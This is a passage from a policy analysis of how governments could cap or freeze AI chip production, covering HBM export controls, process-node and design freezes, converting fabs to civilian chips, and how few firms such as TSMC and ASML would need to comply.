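The control also did not reduce HBM production. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* predicted that Nvidia, AMD and other designers would benefit from the memory that China could no longer buy. Within a year, American designers were using nearly all of the supply. Samsung had to find other customers. Its recovery since then suggests that a memory maker can lose a large market without lasting harm if demand elsewhere is strong, but a worldwide cap would leave no other AI customers.

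The January 2026 rule on chip exports has since allowed some packaged memory to be exported again. Each Nvidia H200 approved under it carries 141 gigabytes of HBM. In May CNAS called for stronger controls on HBM, partly because American companies were short of it. China is building its own HBM industry, led by the memory maker CXMT, so a cap that only the three current suppliers observed would become less effective over time.

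## Freezing process nodes and chip design

Governments could go beyond limiting an accelerator's memory and stop the chips themselves from improving, by freezing the process node, the accelerator designs or both. Freezing the node alone would slow progress in AI computing less than one might expect, because most of the recent gains have come from other sources.

### What made chips faster

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compares the company's K20X chip from 2012 with its B200 from 2024. The B200 can perform about 5,000 times as many operations per second when running a neural network. Dally divides the gain roughly as follows.

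| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits to 4) | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Process node (from 28 to 4 nanometres) | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Two large dies joined as one chip | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 4,800 |

Shorter numbers save so much because multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy to about a quarter. The gain from instructions comes from spending less energy on fetching and decoding them. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that fetching and decoding a simple instruction took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic itself. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers, which has reduced this overhead to about 11 per cent.

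The computing power used to train a leading model rose about ten-millionfold over the same period. Faster chips account for a factor of 5,000, and running more of them together accounts for the remaining factor of 2,000. The process node contributed a factor of three.

That factor is probably too low, because Dally measures the node's contribution by performance per watt, and smaller transistors also let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion. Transistor density rose roughly tenfold, after adjusting for the B200's larger area of silicon. If the node contributed a factor of between three and ten over 12 years, the annual gain was 10 to 21 per cent.

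The 5,000-fold figure also counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for the length of the numbers and ignores the gain from skipping zeros. By that measure, the B200 is about 320 times as fast as the K20X, which is growth of 62 per cent a year. Without the node's contribution, growth would have been 33 to 47 per cent a year.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also finds that 16-bit performance grew by 62 per cent a year, based on 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007. Performance per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year and memory bandwidth by only 23 per cent. For the fastest chip of each year, 16-bit performance per watt rose by 55 per cent a year. Epoch AI's older estimates were lower, at 36 per cent a year for performance per chip and 30 per cent for performance per dollar,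 partly because they included many less common devices. Epoch AI now weights chips by how much buyers spend on them and estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

### Two generations on nearly the same node

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and B300 gives a rough idea of how much chips could still improve if process nodes were frozen. TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes, so most of the difference between them comes from design, packaging and memory. The table gives the B300's performance relative to the H100's, using Epoch AI's prices and rated power of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,100 watts for the B300.

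| B300 relative to H100 | 16-bit arithmetic | TPP at best precision |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Per area of wafer | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| Per watt | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Per dollar | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Performance per dollar can more than double in about three years with almost no change in process node. But the figures in the right-hand column depend on 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run models rather than train them. For 16-bit training, performance per dollar improved by about 15 per cent a year. Much of the gain per chip came from using twice as much silicon.

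### How much growth a freeze would leave

If a freeze removed the 10 to 21 per cent that comes from the node, chip output would still grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 a year, instead of the present 2.5. After a three-year pause, the stock would be 10 to 13 times its starting size, compared with 15.6 times with no limit and 2.8 times if governments froze output.

Freezing designs as well would slow growth further. If performance per dollar stopped improving, output would grow only as fast as spending, about 1.7 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The stock would still reach about 6.5 times its starting size. Buyers might also get more for their money from existing designs. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, largely because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices and avoids Nvidia's much higher margin. Under a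 design freeze, competition could force Nvidia to cut its prices.

The process node may matter more in future because some of the other sources of performance gains are running out. Instruction overhead is already down to 11 per cent, so eliminating it would save little. Nvidia cannot repeat the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Joining more dies uses more wafers and packaging, which are both scarce.

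Dally is more optimistic. He thinks formats well below four bits are possible and that there is room for several more doublings, though they will be harder to achieve. His company sells designs and buys its manufacturing from others, so he has some reason to stress design. But there is evidence for his view. Nvidia researchers built a tiny experimental accelerator on TSMC's 5-nanometre process that performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. That is nearly five times the rated efficiency of the B200, which is made on a newer node. The prototype ran at very low voltage and lacked most of what a full accelerator needs, so a commercial chip would achieve only part of this gain.

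Over decades, a node freeze would have a much larger effect. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, which would take 16 to 24 years at the average pace since 2012. If node improvements kept contributing 10 to 21 per cent a year, as they have in the past, their contribution would compound to a factor of between 6 and 46 over a 20-year pause.

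### Where the leading fabs stand

TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025. It is the company's first process with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side and reduces leakage. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC claims that N2 offers either 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power, and fits at least 15 per cent more transistors in the same area. The power saving would allow about 1.4 times as much work per watt, but an accelerator would gain less because it spends much of its energy moving data.

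Samsung and Intel have competing processes in the 2-nanometre class. Intel's version, 18A, already delivers power from the back of the wafer. On older chips, the power lines and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Moving the power lines underneath leaves more room for signal wires and wastes less energy. In 2025, TSMC said it planned to introduce this design with its A16 process in the second half of 2026 and follow it with the denser A14 process in 2028.

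High-numerical-aperture (high-NA) EUV machines collect light over a wider angle, so they can print finer lines in one exposure. Intel planned to use them for its 14A process, while TSMC said it could make A14 without them. Chipmakers can often print the same pattern with several exposures on an ordinary EUV machine, but this takes longer and creates more chances for error.

AI accelerators tend to reach a new process node later than phone chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process and its Rubin chips a 3-nanometre one. If governments froze manufacturing at the 2-nanometre level now, phone makers would soon be affected, but Nvidia could still advance by a full node. The effect on AI might not be noticeable until 2028 or later.

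### What governments could prohibit

A freeze would first need to define a node, and node names are a poor guide to feature size. According to Dally, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes, though the names imply a factor of seven. Manufacturers also improve a process after launching it, and TSMC's 4-nanometre process is a refined version of its 5-nanometre one. A rule would have to limit physical features such as wire spacing and transistor density, and probably energy use as well.

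**Research.** The treaty draft would restrict advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components". Phones and accelerators use the same transistors, so this could cover most research on advanced manufacturing. It would bind universities and equipment makers as well as chip companies, and the draft also forbids funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the main hardware companies, compared with perhaps 5,000 researchers at the leading AI developers. They therefore suggest monitoring the companies instead of individuals, arguing that a small group could not build its own fab. Inspectors might easily miss a secret laboratory, but they would have a much better chance of noticing an attempt to mass-produce chips using its results. A research freeze would cause wider losses than any other form of freeze, and they would be the hardest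 to estimate, because today's transistor research leads to products of all kinds a decade or more later.

A ban on installing new chipmaking tools would apply to a few equipment makers and the chipmakers that buy from them. A breach would be hard to hide, since a high-NA EUV machine weighs about 150 tonnes and takes months to install. But ordinary EUV machines can make both 5-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers, so a ban on high-NA machines alone would hold back Intel more than TSMC. A ban on all new EUV machines would limit production capacity, and phone and laptop makers would have to compete with AI companies for the available wafers.

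Governments could let research continue but freeze volume production by forbidding fabs to sell chips made on any node newer than the present one. The rule would mainly bind TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Anyone could check their products by buying a device and examining its processor under a microscope. In 2023 the firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone this way and identified a 7-nanometre chip made in China. Private or military chips that never reached the market would be harder to check. Fabs could also keep developing newer processes on pilot lines, so several postponed advances might arrive together once the freeze ended.

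A freeze would affect phones the most. Their processors would miss power savings of up to 30 per cent per node, though the effect on battery life would be smaller because the screen and radio also use power. Most chips in cars come from much older nodes, so carmakers would lose little apart from better computers for automated driving.

A general node freeze would also hurt scientific computing. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need, and Nvidia has been removing the circuits for it to make room for AI circuits. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's chips peaked with the H100 in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's top chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at this kind of arithmetic. Scientists therefore depend increasingly on other processors, which the freeze would also hold back.

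**Accelerators on new nodes.** The narrowest rule would let phones and scientific processors move to 2 nanometres but keep AI chips at 3. It would apply to accelerator designers and the fabs that take their orders, so it would mainly burden AI. It would be fairly easy to apply because a fab knows which customer's chip it is making. It would also take effect sooner than a general freeze, since AMD has already announced an accelerator with 2-nanometre dies. However, the rule would require a definition of an AI chip, which raises the same difficulties as it does for a production cap.

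Dally estimates that designing a new Nvidia GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. Most of that work happens on computers, where inspectors could easily miss it. Manufacturing is a better place to enforce a design freeze, because every new chip needs its own set of patterned masks. Fabs could agree to make accelerators only from masks on an approved list. Phones and cars would be mostly unaffected, but AI users would miss out on the electricity savings from newer chips. Regulators would also have to decide whether a fix to a faulty design counted as a new design. Designers could keep working during the freeze and have better designs ready when it ended.

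### A freeze compared with a performance cap

If governments already limit output in H100-equivalents, a freeze adds little protection against the overhang, because each faster chip uses up more of the quota. Better nodes would then mostly save wafers and electricity, which is useful if existing AI services keep running.

A freeze would do more to keep small clusters expensive. Very few individuals can afford the 16 H100s that the treaty draft leaves unmonitored, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, the same computing power would cost about $150,000 after three years and $9,000 after ten. If the node were frozen, the price after ten years would be between $23,000 and $63,000. Scher and colleagues also point out that a data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity and is therefore easier to hide. A production cap would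 keep prices up by making chips scarce, but it would not limit how powerful each smuggled chip is.

A training threshold's effectiveness depends only partly on hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let developers build more capable models below that limit. Barnett cites estimates of these gains ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Even a threefold gain would match in one year what Dally attributes to process technology over 12 years. If governments can restrict only one kind of research, restricting algorithm research would protect the threshold far better than restricting hardware research.

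A freeze would also do little to lengthen breakout time. N2's claimed gains in density and speed would together give about a third more computing power per wafer, if a chip could use both at once. Idle fab capacity, which a node freeze would leave in place, is a much bigger danger because a state that abandoned a replacement quota and returned its fabs to full production could increase output about sixfold.

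A narrow ban on developing ways to make AI chips without enormous fabs still seems worth having. Monitoring depends on the chips coming from a few such fabs, so a method that didn't need them would undermine any production cap. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. The ban would have little effect on phone makers and scientists today, and governments could adopt it without stopping the move to 2 nanometres.

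## Moving fab capacity to civilian chips

A cap on accelerators would leave many production lines short of work. If they stood idle, their owners would lose money, and a government that broke the agreement could restart them. Governments could instead encourage the owners to make chips for phones, laptops and other civilian products. This would make a cap easier for chipmakers to accept and give consumers some relief from the high prices the AI boom has caused. But some production steps are far easier to convert than others, and the ones that are easy to convert could also be switched back to making accelerators.

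### What each step could make instead

Logic fabs would need the least change. TSMC already makes phone and laptop processors on the same 3- and 4-nanometre processes as accelerators, using different masks. If a phone chip is already in production, the fab can start more wafers of it, and the extra chips will be ready in three to four months. A new design would take a year or longer.

Wafers already in the fab are harder to deal with, because a half-finished accelerator cannot become a phone chip. At the 2026 rate of output, three to four months of production equals 7.5 to 10 million H100-equivalents, but a replacement quota might allow only 5 million in the first year. Governments would have to scrap some of these wafers or subtract them from later quotas.

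Moving fab capacity to civilian chips would partly reverse a recent shift at TSMC, where smartphones fell from 46 to 29 per cent of revenue as high-performance computing grew, according to SemiAnalysis. AI used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but most accelerator families have since been moving to 3 nanometres. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures include the server processors and networking chips that accelerators need.

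Deloitte argues that fabs would probably not go idle if AI demand fell, because AI chips use a small part of manufacturing capacity. This is true of the industry as a whole but not of the 3-nanometre lines. Across the industry, perhaps 20 million of the roughly one trillion chips sold each year are AI chips.

Memory lines are also fairly easy to convert, because the same lines make HBM and standard DRAM (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). To switch to standard DRAM, a manufacturer would change the masks and leave out the vertical connections and the stacking. The machines for those steps would have few other uses. TrendForce forecasts that HBM will take 30 per cent of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. AI's total share of memory is larger because its servers also use ordinary DRAM and flash storage.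 The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders absorb about half of the world's capacity for both (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes*).

Memory makers already shift production between HBM and general-purpose memory when prices change. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* describes a reported plan to move about 80,000 wafers a month to general-purpose memory as Samsung cut back its older HBM. Shortly before, TrendForce had reported that Samsung also planned to raise its total HBM capacity from 170,000 to about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, partly by converting existing lines. By TrendForce's estimate, a wafer of DDR5 server memory has earned more than a wafer of HBM since early 2026. At those prices, a manufacturer would gain revenue by switching to DDR5, at least until the extra supply pushed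 prices down.

Switching to a different type of memory takes longer. Li and Chen's *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND, converts Hwaseong Line 12 to 1c DRAM* describes the closure of an old flash-memory line with a capacity of 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Samsung told customers about the closure in 2025 and planned to stop the line as early as March 2026, then convert it to handle part of the DRAM process.

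Advanced packaging has the fewest other uses. The four largest accelerator designers took about 84 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Phones and laptops mostly use simpler packages, and ordinary memory doesn't need CoWoS. Some server and networking chips do, but not nearly enough to replace the demand from accelerators. Analysts expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Most of that capacity would be idle under a replacement quota that cut accelerator output to a sixth.

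### What a million accelerators would free

Nvidia's B300 is a useful example because its generation, Blackwell, is still outselling the newer Rubin in 2026. Roughly 60 B300 dies fit on a wafer, enough for 30 accelerators with two dies each. If 70 per cent of the dies work and 95 per cent of the packages survive assembly, one wafer yields about 20 finished accelerators, which matches Deloitte's figure for AI chips in general. A million B300s therefore use

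1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50,000 logic wafers

Epoch AI estimates die yields at advanced nodes at between 50 and 85 per cent, so the real number could be from about 41,000 to 70,000.

A high-end phone processor measures about 100 square millimetres, and around 600 fit on a wafer. If 500 of them work, 50,000 wafers would yield 25 million processors. Epoch AI estimates that a 5-nanometre wafer costs $17,500, so the silicon in each working processor would cost $35.

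The memory in those million accelerators, 288 gigabytes each, would go further. At the ratio of three that Chiam and colleagues give for the wafer area per bit of HBM and ordinary DRAM, the same wafers could produce

288 million GB × 3 ≈ 860 million GB of ordinary memory

That is enough for about 108 million phones with 8 gigabytes each, more than four times as many as the converted logic wafers could supply with processors. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a gigawatt of Rubin data-centre capacity takes about 55,000 3-nanometre logic wafers and 170,000 memory (DRAM) wafers.

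Some memory would become available without any conversion. In Nvidia's racks, each server processor works with two accelerators and has its own ordinary DRAM, 512 gigabytes in the Blackwell generation and 1,536 in the Rubin generation. A million fewer B300s in such racks would free about 260 million gigabytes for other buyers, and a million fewer Rubins about 770 million.

A replacement quota of 5 million H100-equivalents would cut 2026 output by about 25 million H100-equivalents, or 10 million B300s. The table compares the capacity this would free with one year's world supply. The phone figure uses IDC's forecast for 2026. The memory figure uses an estimate from TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) that the world can make about 40 billion gigabytes of DRAM in 2026.

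| Output after conversion | 1 million fewer B300s | 10 million fewer B300s | The larger amount compared with world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 50,000 | 500,000 | About 12 per cent of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers |
| Phone processors from those wafers | 25 million | 250 million | 23 per cent of phones shipped |
| Ordinary memory from HBM wafers | 0.86 billion GB | 8.6 billion GB | About 24 per cent of ordinary DRAM |

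The logic figures are low because they include only the accelerator dies. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers bound for smartphones in 2026 could make about 0.7 million Rubins instead. That is 156,000 wafers per million accelerators, three times the B300 figure, presumably because their calculation includes the processors and networking chips in the same racks. At that rate, making a million fewer accelerators would free enough wafers for nearly 80 million phone processors.

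### Who would buy the output

Consumers are short of memory. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and phone and computer makers have been passing on the cost. According to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese news article on IDC's December forecast, the average phone will cost $586 in 2026, 28.7 per cent more than the year before. Phone shipments are forecast to fall 14 per cent to 1.09 billion, and PC shipments almost as much, to 255 million. The average price overstates how much individual models will go up, because some cheap devices are disappearing from the market.

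IDC expects 2027 to be worse, with an average phone price of $682 and a further 12.6 per cent fall in shipments (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC sees no relief until late 2028 and that analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools. These forecasts do not assume a government-ordered conversion, but they are a reason to doubt that consumers would benefit quickly from one.

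A replacement quota would free more memory than is needed to lower prices. In March, Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent fall in consumer device shipments would free about 1.4 billion gigabytes, roughly 3 per cent of DRAM demand, and judged that too little to change the market much. Converting the HBM wafers for 1.6 million B300s would yield the same amount. Restoring the 14 per cent of shipments that phone and PC makers are losing in 2026 would take about 1.9 billion gigabytes, or the wafers for 2.2 million B300s. Prices would probably start to fall substantially once the wafers for somewhere between two and four million accelerators were converted, though growing demand from ordinary servers could raise that threshold.

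A glut is likely at ten million. DRAM capacity usually grows by 10 to 15 per cent a year, so conversion would add about two years' growth at once, while AI companies bought less ordinary memory for new servers. Fortune (2026) describes the industry's cycle of high prices, overinvestment and collapse. Memory makers would probably respond by idling some of the converted lines. To keep them running, a government could phase in the conversion over several years, but it would have to accept more accelerators in the meantime.

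Unmet demand for advanced logic is harder to find. Apple has said that it cannot get all the chips it wants from TSMC, and CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for such steady customers even at lower prices. But high memory prices have also reduced demand for phone processors (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*). Phone makers would have little use for converted logic lines until memory became cheaper, so converting memory lines first would make sense.

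Even a full recovery in phone sales might not use all the freed capacity. IDC's figures imply that phone makers will ship about 180 million fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, but the table's 500,000 wafers could make 250 million processors. Many of the lost sales are also cheap phones, which often use processors from older fabs. The mismatch is larger on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. If AI's share of present output fell from 60 to 10 per cent, other customers would have to buy more than twice as much as they do now to keep those lines full. TSMC would have to cut its prices or leave some lines idle.

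Server processors may be a better outlet than phones. Patel said TSMC prefers to give them capacity because it expects their sales to grow more steadily than accelerator sales, and CNAS expects shortages as AI agents do more work that runs on ordinary processors. Demand for these processors could grow during a pause if existing AI stayed in use. Carmakers would gain much less because they mostly use older nodes, though a chip shortage in 2021 cost them an estimated $210 billion in sales and left unfinished cars waiting for parts that cost a few dollars.

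### Why converted capacity would still be a risk

Conversion would stop factories from adding to the stock of AI chips, but it would preserve most of their ability to make accelerators. A logic fab that had switched to phone chips would keep its machines and could return to accelerators as soon as it had the masks. It might restart accelerator production faster than an idle fab, because its staff would have kept working and its machines would still be calibrated. Samsung's plans to expand some HBM production while cutting back older types show that memory lines can also switch in both directions.

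The capacity that could be converted to AI chips could also grow during a pause. Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML will make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027. At that pace, a three-year pause would add more than 200, an increase of at least 70 per cent. If governments let fabs keep expanding for civilian customers, a country that broke the agreement could eventually make many more accelerators than it could before the pause. A chip glut would discourage some of this expansion, but a limit on new chipmaking machines would be more reliable.

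Some civilian chips can also run AI. For the same wafer area, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card provides about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as the B300. If fabs used all 500,000 wafers in the table for similar cards, they would make the equivalent of nearly 9 million H100s, more than the replacement quota. The cards would be worse for training large models, but they would add to the overhang unless the production cap counted them by performance.

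A shortage of HBM and advanced packaging would not prevent all new designs for AI. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for processing long prompts that uses graphics memory and ordinary packaging. It has a single compute die and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, a rated power of about 800 watts. In *Rubin CPX May Be The Secret Sauce Behind NVIDIA’s Next-Gen GeForce RTX*, HotHardware speculated that the same die might later appear in a gaming card, citing its video-processing circuits. Converted HBM lines could supply the graphics memory such chips need. Directing converted lines towards phone processors and ordinary memory would be safer than allowing any product with a civilian label.

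Governments could make conversion harder to reverse by dismantling equipment used only for AI chips. Filling a replacement quota would take only about a sixth of the present packaging lines and HBM stacking machines, and consumers would lose little if the rest were dismantled. The rule would also have to cover Intel and packaging contractors such as Amkor and ASE, which can do some of the same work as TSMC. But dismantling would only delay a reversal, since TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025 alone.

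## How few firms would have to comply

Few companies can make the parts of an accelerator, so restrictions on a handful of them would cover almost the whole market. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares enforcement measures in eight proposals for controlling AI. Only two, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider it feasible to halt production if tracking fails, because few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of EUV machines exist. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which are probably harder to overcome.

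### Shares, substitutes and delays

Nearly every accelerator passes through TSMC. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71 per cent in spring 2025. That figure includes older kinds of chip, and for 5-nanometre and newer processes, Epoch AI assumes a share of 85 to 95 per cent. TSMC also dominates accelerator packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative to its CoWoS process with comparable scale or yield.

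Chip designers are easier to replace. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total for the five companies covered. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, about two-thirds of this supply would disappear at once, but TSMC could then offer Nvidia's production capacity to other designers. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has reserved about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of expected output. Buyers would have a proven alternative in Google's TPUs, since Google already owns more AI computing power than any other company and most of it runs on TPUs.

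The table shows how soon a firm's refusal to supply would affect the number of finished accelerators. The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026, and the designers' shares are for the end of 2025.

| Firm | Share of its market | Nearest substitute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, packaging | Nearly all high-end accelerators | Intel, Samsung, Amkor and ASE, on a much smaller scale | About 2 months |
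| TSMC, logic wafers | 85 to 95 per cent at 5 nanometres and below | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign | 5 to 6 months from the last wafer start |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together | Nearly all HBM (50, 33 and 18 per cent) | Designs without HBM; Chinese memory | 2 to 5 months |
| Nvidia | About 66 per cent | Google's TPUs, then AMD | None, but rivals could start replacing its output within 5 to 6 months |
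| Google, AMD and Amazon | 22, 5 and 5 per cent | Nvidia | None, with similar replacement |
| ASML | All EUV machines | None | About a year, and then only slower growth |
| Zeiss | All mirrors for EUV machines | None | Longer than for ASML |

The memory makers could act almost as fast as TSMC, but only if they acted together. If SK Hynix alone refused to supply HBM, half the supply would remain. Existing stocks would further delay the effect. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Roughly three-quarters of that was for data centres, and Epoch AI assumes that this part is mainly HBM. At the sales rate of late 2025, it would equal about three weeks of the world's HBM supply.

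### Why TSMC matters sooner than ASML

How quickly an order to TSMC cut supply would depend on which stage of production it stopped. If TSMC stopped putting new dies into packaging, finished accelerators would keep coming for about eight weeks. At the 2026 rate of output, they would total about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, almost a full year's replacement quota. If TSMC kept packaging but started no new wafers, finished chips would keep coming for five to six months and total 13 to 16 million H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to cut supply quickly should therefore stop packaging first. It would then have to track millions of unpackaged dies, because a packaging line could turn them into accelerators in two months.

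If ASML stopped selling machines, the ones already in fabs would keep running. LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. Installing one takes about six months and 250 engineers, according to *Supply chain geometry*. The first chips then take another five to six months to make and package. Withholding a machine today would therefore not affect the supply of finished chips for about a year.

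Even then, AI companies could keep growing by taking capacity from phones and laptops. If the four largest accelerator designers had all the advanced logic wafers, instead of the 12 per cent they used in 2025, they could make about eight times as many accelerators, or roughly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, provided memory and packaging kept up. No government would let phone production fall to zero, but half that number would still be well above the 30 million expected for 2026. So if only ASML halted, accelerator output could still grow for several years.

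A halt at Zeiss would take even longer to have an effect, since ASML could first use up the mirrors it had. Each EUV mirror has about 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few atoms thick, on a surface whose bumps are smaller than the width of an atom. Zeiss's capacity to coat these mirrors is one limit on how many machines ASML can build.

A fire at an ASML plant in Berlin in January 2022 is a small example of a supply interruption. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* predicted that late machines would delay new fabs from reaching full capacity and slow the move to newer processes. It described this forecast as speculation and did not suggest that existing lines would stop.

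Withholding service would affect machines that are already installed. ASML has about 10,000 customer support staff, and an idle machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) describes how the company changed its planning of service tools and spare parts. The change reduced very long breakdowns by 20 per cent worldwide, which was worth an estimated €1.5 billion a year to the industry. If costs are proportional to the number of breakdowns, the remaining ones cost about €6 billion a year, even with ASML's full support.

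ASML may also be able to act faster by disabling its EUV machines remotely. It has told the Dutch government that it can do this, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Evertiq's *ASML*. According to the article, the machines would stop anyway without their technicians, but it doesn't give a timeframe. Neither measure can target accelerators alone, because the same machines print phone processors. Withdrawing service therefore makes more sense as a response to a government that seizes a fab or breaks the agreement than as a way to run a cap from year to year.

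### Do controls on production come too late?

Some critics use these delays to argue that policy on chip production matters much less than governments think. If AI advances very quickly, they say, access to chips will depend on the fabs that exist today, because new ones take years to build. If it advances slowly, chips will go to whoever pays most, as Russian oil does despite sanctions, so restrictions would act mainly as a tax. The countries that gain most would then be those that make the best use of AI.

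Specialists in export controls reply that the oil industry has nothing like ASML's monopoly or TSMC's share of advanced production. They estimate that a rule adopted in 2025 could affect what Chinese developers train by 2027 if it covered finished chips, and by about 2030 if it covered the machines that make them. The critics have accepted much of this, including that controls on finished chips could matter. They still doubt that a measure that has no effect until about 2030 will help if AI becomes dangerous before then.

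This dispute is about which country gets the chips. A worldwide cap would reduce the total supply, so it would not depend on keeping chips from the highest bidder, although higher prices would make smuggling more tempting. The critics' point about timing is more relevant. It counts heavily against relying on ASML because, if a pause began in 2027, halting its machine sales would do little in the first year or two, when the stock of chips would be growing fastest.

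### Is one firm enough?

At first, only TSMC would have to comply. All the large accelerator designers outside China depend on it, and Huawei accounted for only about 3 per cent of the capacity shipped by the five leading designers at the end of 2025. If TSMC kept to a replacement quota, no other company could make up the shortfall within a year.

Customers would eventually take their designs elsewhere. By Epoch AI's estimates, TSMC finished about 3.4 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2025. If that was 90 per cent of the world total, other firms made about 380,000. At 20 accelerators per wafer, as with Nvidia's B300, those wafers could have yielded about 19 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times a replacement quota of 5 million. If TSMC's share was 95 per cent, other firms could still have made about 9 million.

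These are upper limits, because Samsung and Intel need much of that capacity for phone and laptop processors and might get fewer working dies per wafer. Moving a design to another manufacturer would take a year or longer, and production would take another five to six months. TSMC's compliance alone might therefore hold down world output for about a year and a half, which would be enough for a short pause but not for one of three years or more.

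After TSMC, Samsung would be the most important firm to include. It makes advanced logic, HBM and its own advanced packages, so it could build a complete accelerator without TSMC or SK Hynix. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both Samsung and Intel had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first was due. Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung still has to improve the yield of its 2-nanometre process to win orders for advanced chips. But Samsung would not be starting from nothing, because Nvidia used it for a generation of gaming cards in 2020 and it signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 that includes AI chips for Tesla.

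Intel has its own EUV machines and advanced packaging but would need to buy HBM. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government funding, plans to start volume production at 2 nanometres in 2027. It will be small at first and has yet to show that it can make large chips with good yields. A cap written today could leave Rapidus out without much immediate harm, but should include it if the cap is meant to last a decade.

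Any company-wide commitment by TSMC would cover its foreign plants. Its first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, and CNAS reports plans for five more as part of a $165 billion investment. If the United States left the agreement and kept the Arizona plant running, it would initially lack enough packaging capacity. Amkor plans to open a packaging plant nearby in 2028, which would ease that shortage. TSMC's operating plant in Japan makes older types of chips.

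An order to TSMC would not cover finished chips already in warehouses. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion at cost in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and the same amount of unfinished goods. The 700,000 H200s it reportedly held at the end of 2025 would equal 14 per cent of a year's replacement quota. A cap should therefore count deliveries from stock as well as new production.

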